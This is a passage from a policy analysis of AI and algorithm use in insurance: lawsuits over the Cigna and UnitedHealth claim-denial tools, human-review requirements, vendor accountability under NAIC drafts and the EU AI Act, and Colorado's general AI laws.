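In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California that July. They allege that a system called PxDx flags treatments that do not match preset criteria, and that Cigna's doctors then deny payment for them in batches of hundreds or thousands. They say the doctors rejected more than 300,000 requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 requests would take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 70 doctors working full time for two months.

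Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that the company broke federal benefits law. It also argues that its process satisfies California's rule because medical directors, who are doctors, approve or deny the claims. In a parallel suit in Connecticut, Cigna called the news article behind the case "misleading", according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

Judge Dale Drozd let part of the California case continue in March 2025. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he held that Cigna could not read that promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage he had to assume the patients' account was true,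 and he has not found that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

The judge did weigh evidence on whether PxDx had reviewed the plaintiffs' claims, and he sided with Cigna on three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter, and that no such letter existed for those three, who included Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the plaintiff listed first in the case. They offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge concluded that PxDx had not reviewed their claims. Patients can evidently misjudge which system handled their claims, so a law requiring insurers to name the software in every denial letter would help both patients and insurers.

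The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not shown which plan terms covered their treatments, but allowed them to try again. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides proposed a deadline of October 29 for the plaintiffs to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other customers. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

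Whether a law covers a tool also depends on how it defines AI. The patients describe PxDx as checking claims against a list, which is much simpler than machine learning. Maryland's law would probably cover it, because the law applies to AI, algorithms and "other software". Nebraska's law refers to an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm", according to Mondaq, so an insurer there could argue that the law doesn't cover a simple matching tool.

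### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

Patients' families and others sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool from its naviHealth subsidiary that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to refuse coverage, including for stays in skilled nursing facilities.

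UnitedHealth says the case against it rests on a "faulty premise". A company spokesperson said the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations", according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them. He kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining claims therefore depend on what the company promised its members, and an insurer with vaguer documents might have avoided them.

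The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs much of the evidence they wanted, including documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, and how much the company expected to save on this kind of care by buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The company can keep the source code and underlying data private.

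The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the software caused the increase, because the company brought in a new manager for these claims at the same time. Some of the additional denials may also have been correct.

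The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14, 2026, to submit expert evidence on class certification. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add the filed-rate defense late. This defense generally stops customers from challenging prices that a company has filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth wants to use it against the plaintiffs' claim that they overpaid for plans that did not deliver what was promised, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). As of August, no court had decided whether nH Predict had replaced doctors' judgment.

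### What a reviewer has to do

Many state bills require human sign-off without specifying how thorough the review must be, as PYMNTS pointed out. A clinician's name appears on the decision whether the doctor accepts the software's refusal in one second or reads the record for ten minutes.

The best-documented account of reviewers' working conditions comes from Debby Day, a doctor who worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported that the company tracked the minutes its doctors spent on each decision. Day said her bosses warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job if she did not work faster. She had been catching mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name or body part. In one case, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient when it was her newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day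 corrected the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial.

This is one former employee's account, and people rather than software made the mistakes. But a reviewer needs time to find an error whether a nurse or a model introduced it, and a speed target discourages reviewers from taking that time.

A quick refusal can be appropriate when, for example, a bill lacks a diagnosis code and a doctor's review would add nothing. KFF notes that state laws mostly cover decisions about medical necessity and do not necessarily cover administrative refusals, such as those for treatments the plan excludes. This limit is reasonable, but it gives insurers a reason to label a doubtful refusal "administrative".

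It is better for states to require particular actions than a minimum time per case, which reviewers could meet by leaving a file open on the screen. California requires the clinician to consider the patient's history, and Indiana requires a person to review the record before AI downcodes a bill. The insurer's computer logs can show whether the reviewer opened the record before denying the claim.

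Regulators could also ask how often reviewers overrule the software. Suppose an insurer's doctors confirm 9,990 of 10,000 recommended refusals. Either the software is nearly perfect or the doctors aren't checking it. To find out, an examiner could give 200 of the files, chosen at random, to independent doctors who don't know what the software recommended. If the independent doctors would have approved 30, about 1,500 of the 10,000 patients were probably refused care they should have had.

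### What overturned denials show

Paul Kidwell of the Connecticut Hospital Association said that most denials are reversed when providers appeal, though he gave no figure. National data exist for Medicare Advantage, whose insurers fully or partly denied about 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023, by KFF's count. Patients and providers appealed 11.7% of those denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the ones appealed. So about 10 of every 100 denials were at least partly reversed on appeal, and about 88 were never appealed.

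The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that nH Predict is wrong about 90% of the time, based on their claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. But people tend to appeal the denials they expect to overturn, so the error rate for all denials is probably lower. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing from the first request, so the original denial may have been correct given the information the insurer had. Insurers also reverse many denials that people made without software, so a high reversal rate does not show that the software did worse than a human reviewer.

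High reversal rates are still evidence of a problem. They mean many patients got care only because someone appealed, and some of those who gave up would probably have won too.

To evaluate the software, a regulator would have to compare how often denials are reversed when it was involved and when it was not. Maryland's quarterly reports could be a start if the commissioner matched them with the results of appeals for similar treatments. Reversal rates may also become harder to interpret. Patients and doctors now use AI to write appeals, according to KFF. If that makes appealing easier, more weak cases will be appealed, and the share that succeed could fall even if insurers' decisions have not improved.

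### Who is outside the state laws

Most people with coverage from a private employer are in self-insured plans, which the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 federal law, exempts from most state insurance laws. KFF expects that ERISA would also override state AI rules on claims review for these plans.

About 154 million Americans under 65 have employer coverage, and about two-thirds of covered workers are in self-insured plans. If the same proportion holds for their families, roughly 100 million people are in self-insured plans. Another 35 million or so are in Medicare Advantage, which follows federal rules. Together, these groups make up about two in five Americans, although the total includes some people in state and local government plans, which ERISA does not cover.

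State law can still protect workers whose employer buys insurance, because ERISA makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance. Judge Drozd held that California's clinician rule qualifies. The rule applies specifically to insurers and changes what they can sell, since Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy that lets someone other than a clinician decide what care is medically necessary. Two people with cards from the same insurer can therefore have different rights if one's employer buys insurance and the other's only hires the insurer to process claims.

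Workers in self-insured plans have some federal protection. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Labor Department hasn't explained what that means when an insurer uses AI. The department sued a large claims administrator, alleging that it denied claims in bulk without considering whether each treatment was necessary. The settlement set up a fund to compensate patients, though the case did not necessarily involve AI. State insurance departments have not yet publicly obtained compensation for people affected by automated decisions.

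Federal rules for Medicare Advantage resemble the stricter state laws. Insurers cannot decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. Federal officials enforce these rules, so a state commissioner who found a bad model in a company's Medicare business would have little power over it. The federal government is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, through a six-state pilot in which technology companies help make some prior authorization decisions.

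Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization requests denied for clinical reasons. The pledge could help people in self-insured plans, but it is voluntary. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will not give this protection to Europeans with private health insurance, because the insurance entry in those rules does not cover claim decisions.

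## Who answers for a model bought from a vendor

State regulators hold the licensed insurer responsible for what happens to its customers, whoever built the model. UnitedHealth owns the company that supplied nH Predict, so a court can order UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works. Many insurers, though, buy models from outside companies that they don't control and that hold no insurance license.

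### One accountable party

A commissioner can fine an insurer, order refunds or suspend its license, but has no comparable power over a software company that sells the insurer a score. Holding the insurer responsible puts the duty where the regulator can enforce it. It also means customers don't have to work out who caused an error. Someone whose roof claim was underpaid by $3,000 can complain to the insurer, which can't send them to a vendor they have never heard of.

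The insurer also made most of the important decisions. It picked the vendor, chose which claims to run through the model, and can stop using it. It can check the results without seeing inside the model, for example by comparing the software's roof estimates with contractors' final bills.

An insurer that finds the estimates run 15% low may struggle to learn why. In August 2026, Imsirovic of AM Best told commissioners that an insurer's dependence on a vendor is a matter of visibility, control and portability, according to NAIC minutes. The insurer may not know which roofs the vendor used to train the model. It may be unable to change the model, or to run it without a suspicious input, which is one way to check whether that input is a proxy for race. If the insurer has rebuilt its claims department around the software, replacing the software could take a year.

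An insurer that buys a model it can't test is in a hard position, but not an unfair one, since nobody forced it to buy the model. The better objection to penalizing the insurer is that, in practice, this gets the model fixed only if the insurer has enough influence over the vendor.

### What the contract should say

The Model Bulletin calls for audit and cooperation clauses in vendor contracts where insurers can get them. An insurer can rely on reports from a qualified auditor instead of auditing the vendor itself. It is also supposed to use its rights under these clauses. Examiners can check the contract's terms on data sources, privacy, intellectual property and confidentiality.

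The bulletin's list omits advance notice of an update and time to stay on the old version, which matter a great deal when the vendor can change the model overnight. Imsirovic said testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain.

Small insurers have the least chance of getting any of this. If a small insurer pays $40,000 a year for a vendor's wildfire score and the vendor's largest customer pays $4 million, the vendor can do without the small insurer's business. An audit might also cost the small insurer more than the score does.

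Large insurers can have far more influence. Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute told regulators about a vendor of car claims software that the Federal Trade Commission investigated around 2003, when vendors in that market wanted to merge. The vendor said an antitrust violation was impossible because insurers had so much economic power over it, and that insurers paid $500,000 to $600,000 to have software developed for them. Vendors seeking approval for a merger have reason to exaggerate their customers' power, but an insurer that pays for custom software can presumably insist on seeing how it works.

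A shared audit would help small insurers. In October 2025, David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, an insurers' trade group, suggested that regulators consider certifying vendors on the basis of audits. One audit could serve 200 insurers, and the smallest would get the same report as the largest. Each insurer would still have to check its own results, because the audit would not show whether the score works on that insurer's customers.

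### The NAIC's framework for vendors

Regulators also have trouble getting information from vendors. Jason Lapham, the Colorado regulator who chairs the NAIC's working group on outside data and models, said in August 2025 that insurers rarely fail to provide information but vendors often do. He gave the example of a large vendor that did not provide customary information Colorado had requested, according to minutes from the NAIC (2025). Regulators then drafted a bulletin telling insurers that they could no longer use the vendor. The information arrived soon afterward, so Colorado dropped the bulletin.

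The working group wants a more regular way to get such answers. It published a draft framework in December 2025 and a much narrower draft, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (NAIC, 2026), in July 2026. The minutes and the earlier draft are in meeting papers from the NAIC (2026).

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Required before insurers may use the vendor's product | Voluntary, in a registry run by the NAIC |
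| Insurance covered | All lines | Property and casualty, such as car and home |
| Uses covered | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing and fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Approval of the vendor's controls | By a regulator or committee | No approval step |
| If the vendor withholds information | The state may bar insurers from using the model | The same |

Between the two drafts, the working group received 23 comment letters. Many commenters opposed compulsory registration, arguing that it would raise costs and drive vendors away. Insurers' groups also doubted that states had the authority to require it. ACLI, the life insurers' trade group, called the plan "unsupported by statutory authority" and said it was unnecessary because the Model Bulletin already covers vendors. The objection about authority is strong, since insurance statutes mostly govern companies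 with insurance licenses. ACLI's argument about the bulletin is weak because the bulletin sets out what insurers should ask of vendors, and Colorado's vendor had refused to answer the regulator.

Commenters also worried about cost. *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (Silverstein, 2025) reported that at the first public discussion, some asked for a registration that would carry over from state to state, and others feared for smaller vendors. A single national registry largely addresses the worry about cost. Verisk, a big supplier of insurance data and models, wanted protection for models that can take years to develop. Others thought the definitions were broad enough to cover ordinary office software. That fear was reasonable, because an Idaho regulator had said in August 2025 that a company that merely stores an insurer's data seemed to fall within the definition then under discussion.

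Consumer advocates wanted to keep the wider scope. Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook compared a light mandatory registration to the forms any new client fills in. But in March 2026 the working group agreed to start with pricing and underwriting, according to Mitchell Williams' *National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) Spring 2026 Meeting Summary* (2026).

Under the July draft, a vendor that registers would disclose who owns it, which officers are responsible, how it governs its data and models, and which insurers have bought them. It would document each model's purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations, performance and validation, and the accuracy, origin and quality controls of its data. It should also explain how consumers can correct their records. Regulators could ask for change logs and the results of any bias tests. The vendor would have to report material changes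 to the registry.

Every year, a senior leader with technical expertise would attest that the controls work and that the products comply with the law in each state where insurers use them. A vendor may find that hard to promise. Gennady Stolyarov, the Nevada regulator, described a company that passed on driving violations from several states' motor vehicle departments. Insurers used the data without knowing which violations Nevada law let them charge for. The resulting price could be illegal even if the records were accurate. The framework would still leave the insurer fully responsible.

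Vendors inclined to withhold information are the least likely to join the voluntary registry. The registry's main leverage is the threat to bar a product, which works best where insurers must file their prices, because a regulator can refuse to consider a filing based on a model nobody will explain. New Hampshire and Nevada already let vendors file pricing models themselves, and a New Hampshire regulator said the vendors seem to value the approval, so pricing vendors may well register.

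Claims software has no such filing. Everson urged regulators to look beyond pricing, because consumers who complain about how software valued their claims are told that the department has no mandate to investigate it. Health insurance is also left out, although Lapham agreed that regulators have heightened concerns about outside models in utilization review. The July draft probably also excludes developers of general AI models, because its definitions cover models made specifically for insurance pricing or underwriting. An insurers' representative had asked in 2025 whether the rules would apply to Google and ChatGPT.

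The NAIC will share information that a vendor marks as confidential only with states that have the authority to keep it secret. Some states may need new statutes to get that authority, and until they pass them, a vendor could keep their regulators from seeing its file in the registry by marking it confidential.

Comments closed on August 5, 2026. A week later the working group discussed the draft and heard from commenters, and the NAIC summary of that meeting records no adoption. The NAIC (2026) scheduled the group's next public meeting for November 16. The July draft is presented as the first phase of a broader framework. Even a finished version would depend on each state's own law.

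### How the EU divides the duties

The EU AI Act gives the vendor legal duties of its own, at least for high-risk systems. From December 2027, a vendor that sells a life underwriting model will be its provider, and the insurer that uses it will be the deployer. If the vendor learns after the sale that the model wrongly refuses people with well-controlled diabetes, it must correct or withdraw the model and tell the insurers that use it. The insurer must report risks to the vendor. An American vendor in the same position owes insurers only what its contracts say.

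An insurer can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, changing it substantially, or using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, an insurer that buys a general office assistant and uses it to score life insurance applicants takes on the provider's duties for that use. The original vendor must then give the insurer information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand. One sentence in the terms of sale may be enough to rule them out.

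For high-risk systems, the Act also requires a written agreement between the provider and the suppliers of its components, including general AI models. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The Model Bulletin calls for insurers to seek similar terms only where they are available, so a small European life insurer will have a legal argument for such terms that a small American one lacks.

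Companies that develop general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2, 2025, whatever their customers use the models for. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data, and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties and has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

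### One update under both systems

Suppose a home insurer builds a claims assistant on a developer's general-purpose language model. The assistant reads the policy and the claim file and drafts a decision for an adjuster. Before launch, the insurer tests it on 500 past claims with known correct answers, including 40 from customers who bought extra coverage for sewer backups. Months later, the developer updates the model. If the insurer repeated the test, it might get the following results.

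| Past claims | Wrong before the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with sewer-backup cover | 2 | 12 |
| 460 others | 18 | 8 |
| All 500 | 20 | 20 |

The assistant is still right 96% of the time and has improved on most claims, but its error rate on sewer-backup claims has risen from 5% to 30%. Suppose the insurer handles 2,500 claims a month, 200 of them for sewer backup, and all the errors are refusals of valid claims. If adjusters accept the drafts, wrong refusals of sewer-backup claims rise from 10 a month to 60. An insurer that tests every three months could wrongly refuse an extra 150 customers before noticing, and one that checks only overall accuracy would not notice.

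In the United States, the insurer answers for every one of those refusals. Fifty extra mistakes of the same kind each month would look like a general business practice, which is what state claims laws usually forbid. The commissioner could order the company to pay the claims, and the company could not defend itself by blaming the developer. It could try to get the money back from the developer, but standard software contracts often cap what a customer can recover. The July framework would not help, because it doesn't cover claims. The December draft did, and it would probably have required the developer to tell regulators about the update.

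Under the EU AI Act, the insurer is both the provider and the deployer of the assistant because it built the system for its own use. But the insurer has almost no duties under the Act, because claims handling is not on the high-risk list. It still answers to its customers under insurance and contract law, and EIOPA's opinion says insurers remain responsible for AI they get from others. The Act requires the model's developer to keep its documentation current and make it available to the insurer. An update could prompt the insurer to test the assistant again, but a document about a general model's abilities will not mention sewer-backup cover. The Act does not require the developer to give advance notice of a change or keep the old version running.

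So in both places the customers' protection depends on the insurer rerunning its 500 claims, checking each type separately, and switching only if the new version passes. The insurer already has the test set, so this takes little extra work. It needs the developer to warn it of the change and let it keep using the old version for some time. Some developers let customers stay on a dated version for a while before retiring it. The NAIC could add both terms to the bulletin's list. Its July draft would send notice of changes to a registry for regulators but has no provision for giving insurers access, although they would have to do the retesting.

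### What commissioners heard about AI agents

In an August 2026 presentation, Imsirovic named five factors that determine how much control a system needs. Two of them are sudden vendor updates, which can change how a system behaves even if the insurer changes nothing, and dependence on outside suppliers. The others are the importance of the decision, how much the system does on its own, and whether the company can explain the result. He did not think that agents were automatically riskier than older models. An agent that processes narrowly defined policy changes may need less oversight than a predictive model used to price insurance. The most demanding case he described was an agent that routes and pays claims.

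Many insurers may also depend on the same supplier. If 40 home insurers had built similar assistants on the updated model and all had the same flaw, together they would wrongly refuse 2,000 more customers a month, but each company would see only its own 50. The NAIC's registry would list the buyers of each product, which could help regulators spot such a pattern, but only for pricing and underwriting. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, European supervisors can directly oversee technology companies that many banks and insurers rely on. State commissioners have no equivalent power. The European supervisors named the first 19 companies in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

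Imsirovic wanted insurers to be able to stop an agent and return to a safe version, and Connecticut has since proposed requiring a way to halt unauthorized actions. An insurer can stop an agent by cutting off its access to the insurer's systems, but going back may depend on the vendor, because a company can't return to a model that the developer has retired. Some actions, such as a payment to the wrong person, are also hard to undo. Imsirovic said the approval an agent needs should therefore depend on the action, with more required for changing coverage or issuing a payment than for looking something up.

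Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared an AI agent to a nonhuman employee and thought insurers should plan for its failure as they would for the loss of a key staff member. On that view, insurers need more than a stop switch, because someone has to do the agent's work while it is off.

Insurers have so far given agents little to do. Imsirovic said companies were holding back because of operational and regulatory concerns, and that the agents he saw mainly answered common questions or helped with research. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), an account by a company that sells AI software for claims letters, also reports that he expected the conversation to look different within a year. In November, the head of ACORD, which sets data standards for the industry, described insurers as only beginning to look toward agents, according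 to Blosfield's *Insurance AI's Next Test* (2026).

These are impressions from people who talk to many insurers, and AM Best has no formal process for collecting data on AI governance. The NAIC's questionnaire won't settle the matter either, because the August draft counts generative and agentic models in the same column, so a company with ten chatbots would enter the same number as one with ten agents that pay claims.

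Developers outside insurance are moving faster. Imsirovic cited a review by the UK's AI Security Institute, working with the Bank of England, of more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in another system, rather than just reading from it, grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers that let an agent make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures don't show that insurers are using such tools, but an insurer that wants an agent to pay claims can now buy most of the parts. It should negotiate over updates and old versions before the agent does anything important, while it can still easily choose another supplier.

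## Colorado's general AI law and the limits of state authority

State insurance law puts duties on insurers and almost none on the companies that sell them software. A general AI law can cover both. Colorado has passed both kinds of law under the same governor. Its 2021 insurance statute led to rules that now bind life, car and health insurers, but its 2024 general AI law never applied to anyone, because legislators postponed it in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026.

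### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one. These were decisions about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.

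A property company with 200 employees that used a vendor's software to score rental applicants would have needed a risk management program and an impact assessment every year, with another within 90 days of any major change to the software. It would have had to tell applicants about the software before deciding, and give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible. If it found that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The vendor would also have had to report discrimination, and to document its training data, the software's limits and its checks for bias.

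Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A company that met the specific requirements would have had a presumption in its favor, and small deployers could skip the program and the assessments under certain conditions.

Legislators largely left insurers to the insurance commissioner. An insurer counted as "in full compliance" with the new law if it was subject to the 2021 insurance statute and the commissioner's rules under it. Banks counted as compliant only if their regulators' AI guidance was at least roughly as strict as the new law and required regular audits for discrimination. Read literally, the insurers' exemption covered even the software an insurer used to hire its own staff, which no insurance rule addresses. It also covered developers of insurers' AI, but only those subject to the insurance statute themselves, and few vendors would have been.

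### What replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences them. It drops legal services and narrows housing to buying or renting a home, but otherwise covers the same areas as the law it replaces.

The amended duties are much lighter. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a critical account from a privacy group, lists what legislators removed: the duty of care, risk management programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. The property company will still have to tell applicants that it uses the software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the decision and the software's role, and explain how to get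 more information. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The new statute no longer requires companies to give the main reasons for a refusal, but the attorney general's office has proposed restoring that requirement by rule. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require companies to state the principal reasons specifically, and citing "internal standards" would not be enough. A company that relied on a risk score would have to disclose the score. In the draft's example, a tenant pays a higher deposit because software scored the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100.

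Legislators also added a rule that a human reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not default to the software's answer. This defines human review better than most state laws on health insurance claims do. They also required developers to notify customers of material updates. If a decision breaks discrimination law, courts will divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to make the other cover its share. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before they face a penalty.

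The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* argues that the liability rules may lead companies to keep testing their systems anyway, so they can show they took care. That is plausible for large companies that expect lawsuits. But an applicant who never suspects discrimination won't sue, and without yearly assessments there will be fewer documents to show a pattern.

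### Whether insurers are exempt

Insurers are still mostly exempt. An insurer subject to the 2021 statute is treated as complying with the new law "in the practice of insurance". Legislators removed the exemption for hiring, so an insurer that screens job applicants with software must follow the same rules as other employers. An insurer outside the 2021 statute, such as a title insurer, owes customers only the explanation after a decision against them. Health insurers have a second exemption, for organizations covered by the federal health privacy law.

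The exemption is based on the assumption that insurance rules offer the same protection, but they don't yet do so for home insurance, because the 2021 statute covers home insurers and the governance regulation does not. From January, the general law will give Coloradans a right to an explanation when software causes their rental application to be rejected, but not when it causes their home insurance application to be rejected. The new act lets the commissioner write rules on notices to insurance customers, which could close this gap.

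The exemption no longer names vendors, which could help insurers. A company that sells a life underwriting model in Colorado will apparently have to document the model's limits and tell the insurer about material updates. The NAIC's guidance only encourages insurers to negotiate for these terms. The duty is still weaker than insurers need, because the notice must come "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update, and the vendor does not have to keep the old version running. The developer of a general-purpose language model has neither duty unless it marketed or licensed the model for decisions like underwriting. Vendors to health insurers probably fall under the health privacy exemption.

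| Duty | Insurance rules in Colorado | SB 24-205, which never applied | SB 26-189, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written controls over AI | In force for life, car and health insurers that use outside data | Required | Dropped |
| Reports to the state | Yearly, with an officer's attestation | On request, or after finding discrimination | Dropped |
| Looking for discrimination | Required, but the rule on testing is a draft | Reasonable care and yearly assessments | Dropped; ordinary discrimination law applies |
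| Explanation after a bad decision | Part of complaint handling | Required, with the main reasons | Required within 30 days |
| Duties on vendors | None directly | Reasonable care, documentation and reports | Documentation and notice of updates |

### Why the two laws fared differently

Two laws are a small sample, and they differ in several ways. The insurance statute also passed before ChatGPT made AI a national political issue. Still, their dates and texts rule out some explanations.

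The federal lawsuit came too late to be the main cause of the changes to Colorado's law. The AI developer xAI sued on April 9, 2026, claiming that SB 24-205 was unconstitutional. The Justice Department joined two weeks later, the first time it had intervened in a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Pressure to change the law had begun two years earlier, when Polis signed it with reservations and urged lawmakers to reexamine it before it took effect, as CompliancePoint's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protections* reported at the time. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, and in a special session that August legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026. A working group that Polis set up delivered a new draft in March 2026, according to StateScoop. Goodwin traces the changes in the final law to that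 group's recommendations.

The lawsuit may have sped up the new law's passage. In late April no legislator had introduced a bill based on the draft, and by mid-May the new law had passed. But legislators also had reason to hurry because the session was about to end and the old law was due to take effect on June 30. National Law Review attributes the replacement partly to pressure from the Trump administration. The effect of that pressure is hard to separate from Governor Polis's own views, since he had publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

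Lobbying clearly mattered. In December 2024 the software trade group BSA (2024) sent legislators a copy of the act marked up with its proposed changes. In October 2026, after companies had won most of what they wanted, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked the attorney general to revisit his draft rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. But insurers also lobbied hard, including over the testing rule that the Division of Insurance still hasn't adopted. Lobbying therefore can't explain why one law survived and the other did not, though it may explain why neither now requires companies to measure whether their software treats racial groups unequally.

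Opponents of SB 24-205 seem to have objected more to its duties than to the number of industries it covered. Covering eight areas of life did give the act many more opponents than an insurance law could have had. But its replacement still covers seven, ends the exemption for banks, and had several Republican sponsors, while the 2024 act had only Democratic ones.

The best-supported explanation is that insurance already had a regulator and its rules were phased in. The insurance statute let the Division write its rules in stages, so the Division could postpone the disputed testing rule and keep the rest. SB 24-205 set a single start date for nearly all its duties, so an objection to any of them became an argument for delaying them all. The EU's high-risk duties for insurance and other listed uses also shared a start date, and lawmakers postponed them together.

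The attorney general had no comparable staff to build on. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first year of work on the new law, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, which is very little for a law covering schools, employers, landlords, lenders and public agencies. The department has other lawyers who can bring cases, but the Division of Insurance already licenses the companies it regulates and can examine them without first suspecting a violation.

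In his cover letter to the October draft, the attorney general said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) wrote that such a promise doesn't bind future decisions and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. He also pointed out that the department had published no estimate of the cost.

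The Division's first rule took effect 28 months after the 2021 statute. SB 24-205 was originally due to start about 21 months after Polis signed it, but legislators replaced it after 24 months. If the new law starts on schedule, it will do so 31 months after that signing, three months longer than the insurance rule took. The outcomes differ more than the timing, since insurers got binding rules on how they govern AI, while other companies got a duty to explain themselves.

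### General laws in other states

In other states too, general AI laws have taken effect where they require little. Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025. Texas legislators first proposed a broad bill on high-risk systems but passed a short list of banned uses, which took effect in January 2026.

Connecticut is the closest match to Colorado, because it also regulates insurers' AI separately. Its Senate passed broad bills in 2024 and 2025, but both died in the House. The narrower Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act followed in 2026, and its first duties began on October 1. One requires employers to disclose in their legal notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Two months is too short to judge how the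 law works. The state's insurance department issued its AI bulletin more than two and a half years before those duties began, without needing a new statute. It was faster partly because the bulletin is only guidance.

California is a better test of whether an existing regulator helps, because it has an agency dedicated to privacy. The agency's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules cover a system only if it makes a significant decision without real human involvement, while Colorado's require only that the system's output be more than a trivial factor. A lender whose staff properly review each software score would therefore be covered in Colorado but not in California. California gives people more rights once they are covered, including in many cases a right to opt out or appeal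 to a human. Its rules do not list insurance among the covered decisions.

So a general law with its own regulator can produce detailed duties, though California's apply to fewer systems. This supports the idea that the regulator matters, but it also suggests that legislators and agencies tend to apply stricter rules to fewer systems.

### The federal threat

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". He also told the Commerce Department to list problematic state AI laws, and threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states that have them (Levy, 2026, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*). The order makes no exception for insurance. The White House said it wouldn't target state laws that protect consumers, but the Justice Department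 went to court against SB 24-205, which was officially an act "concerning consumer protections".

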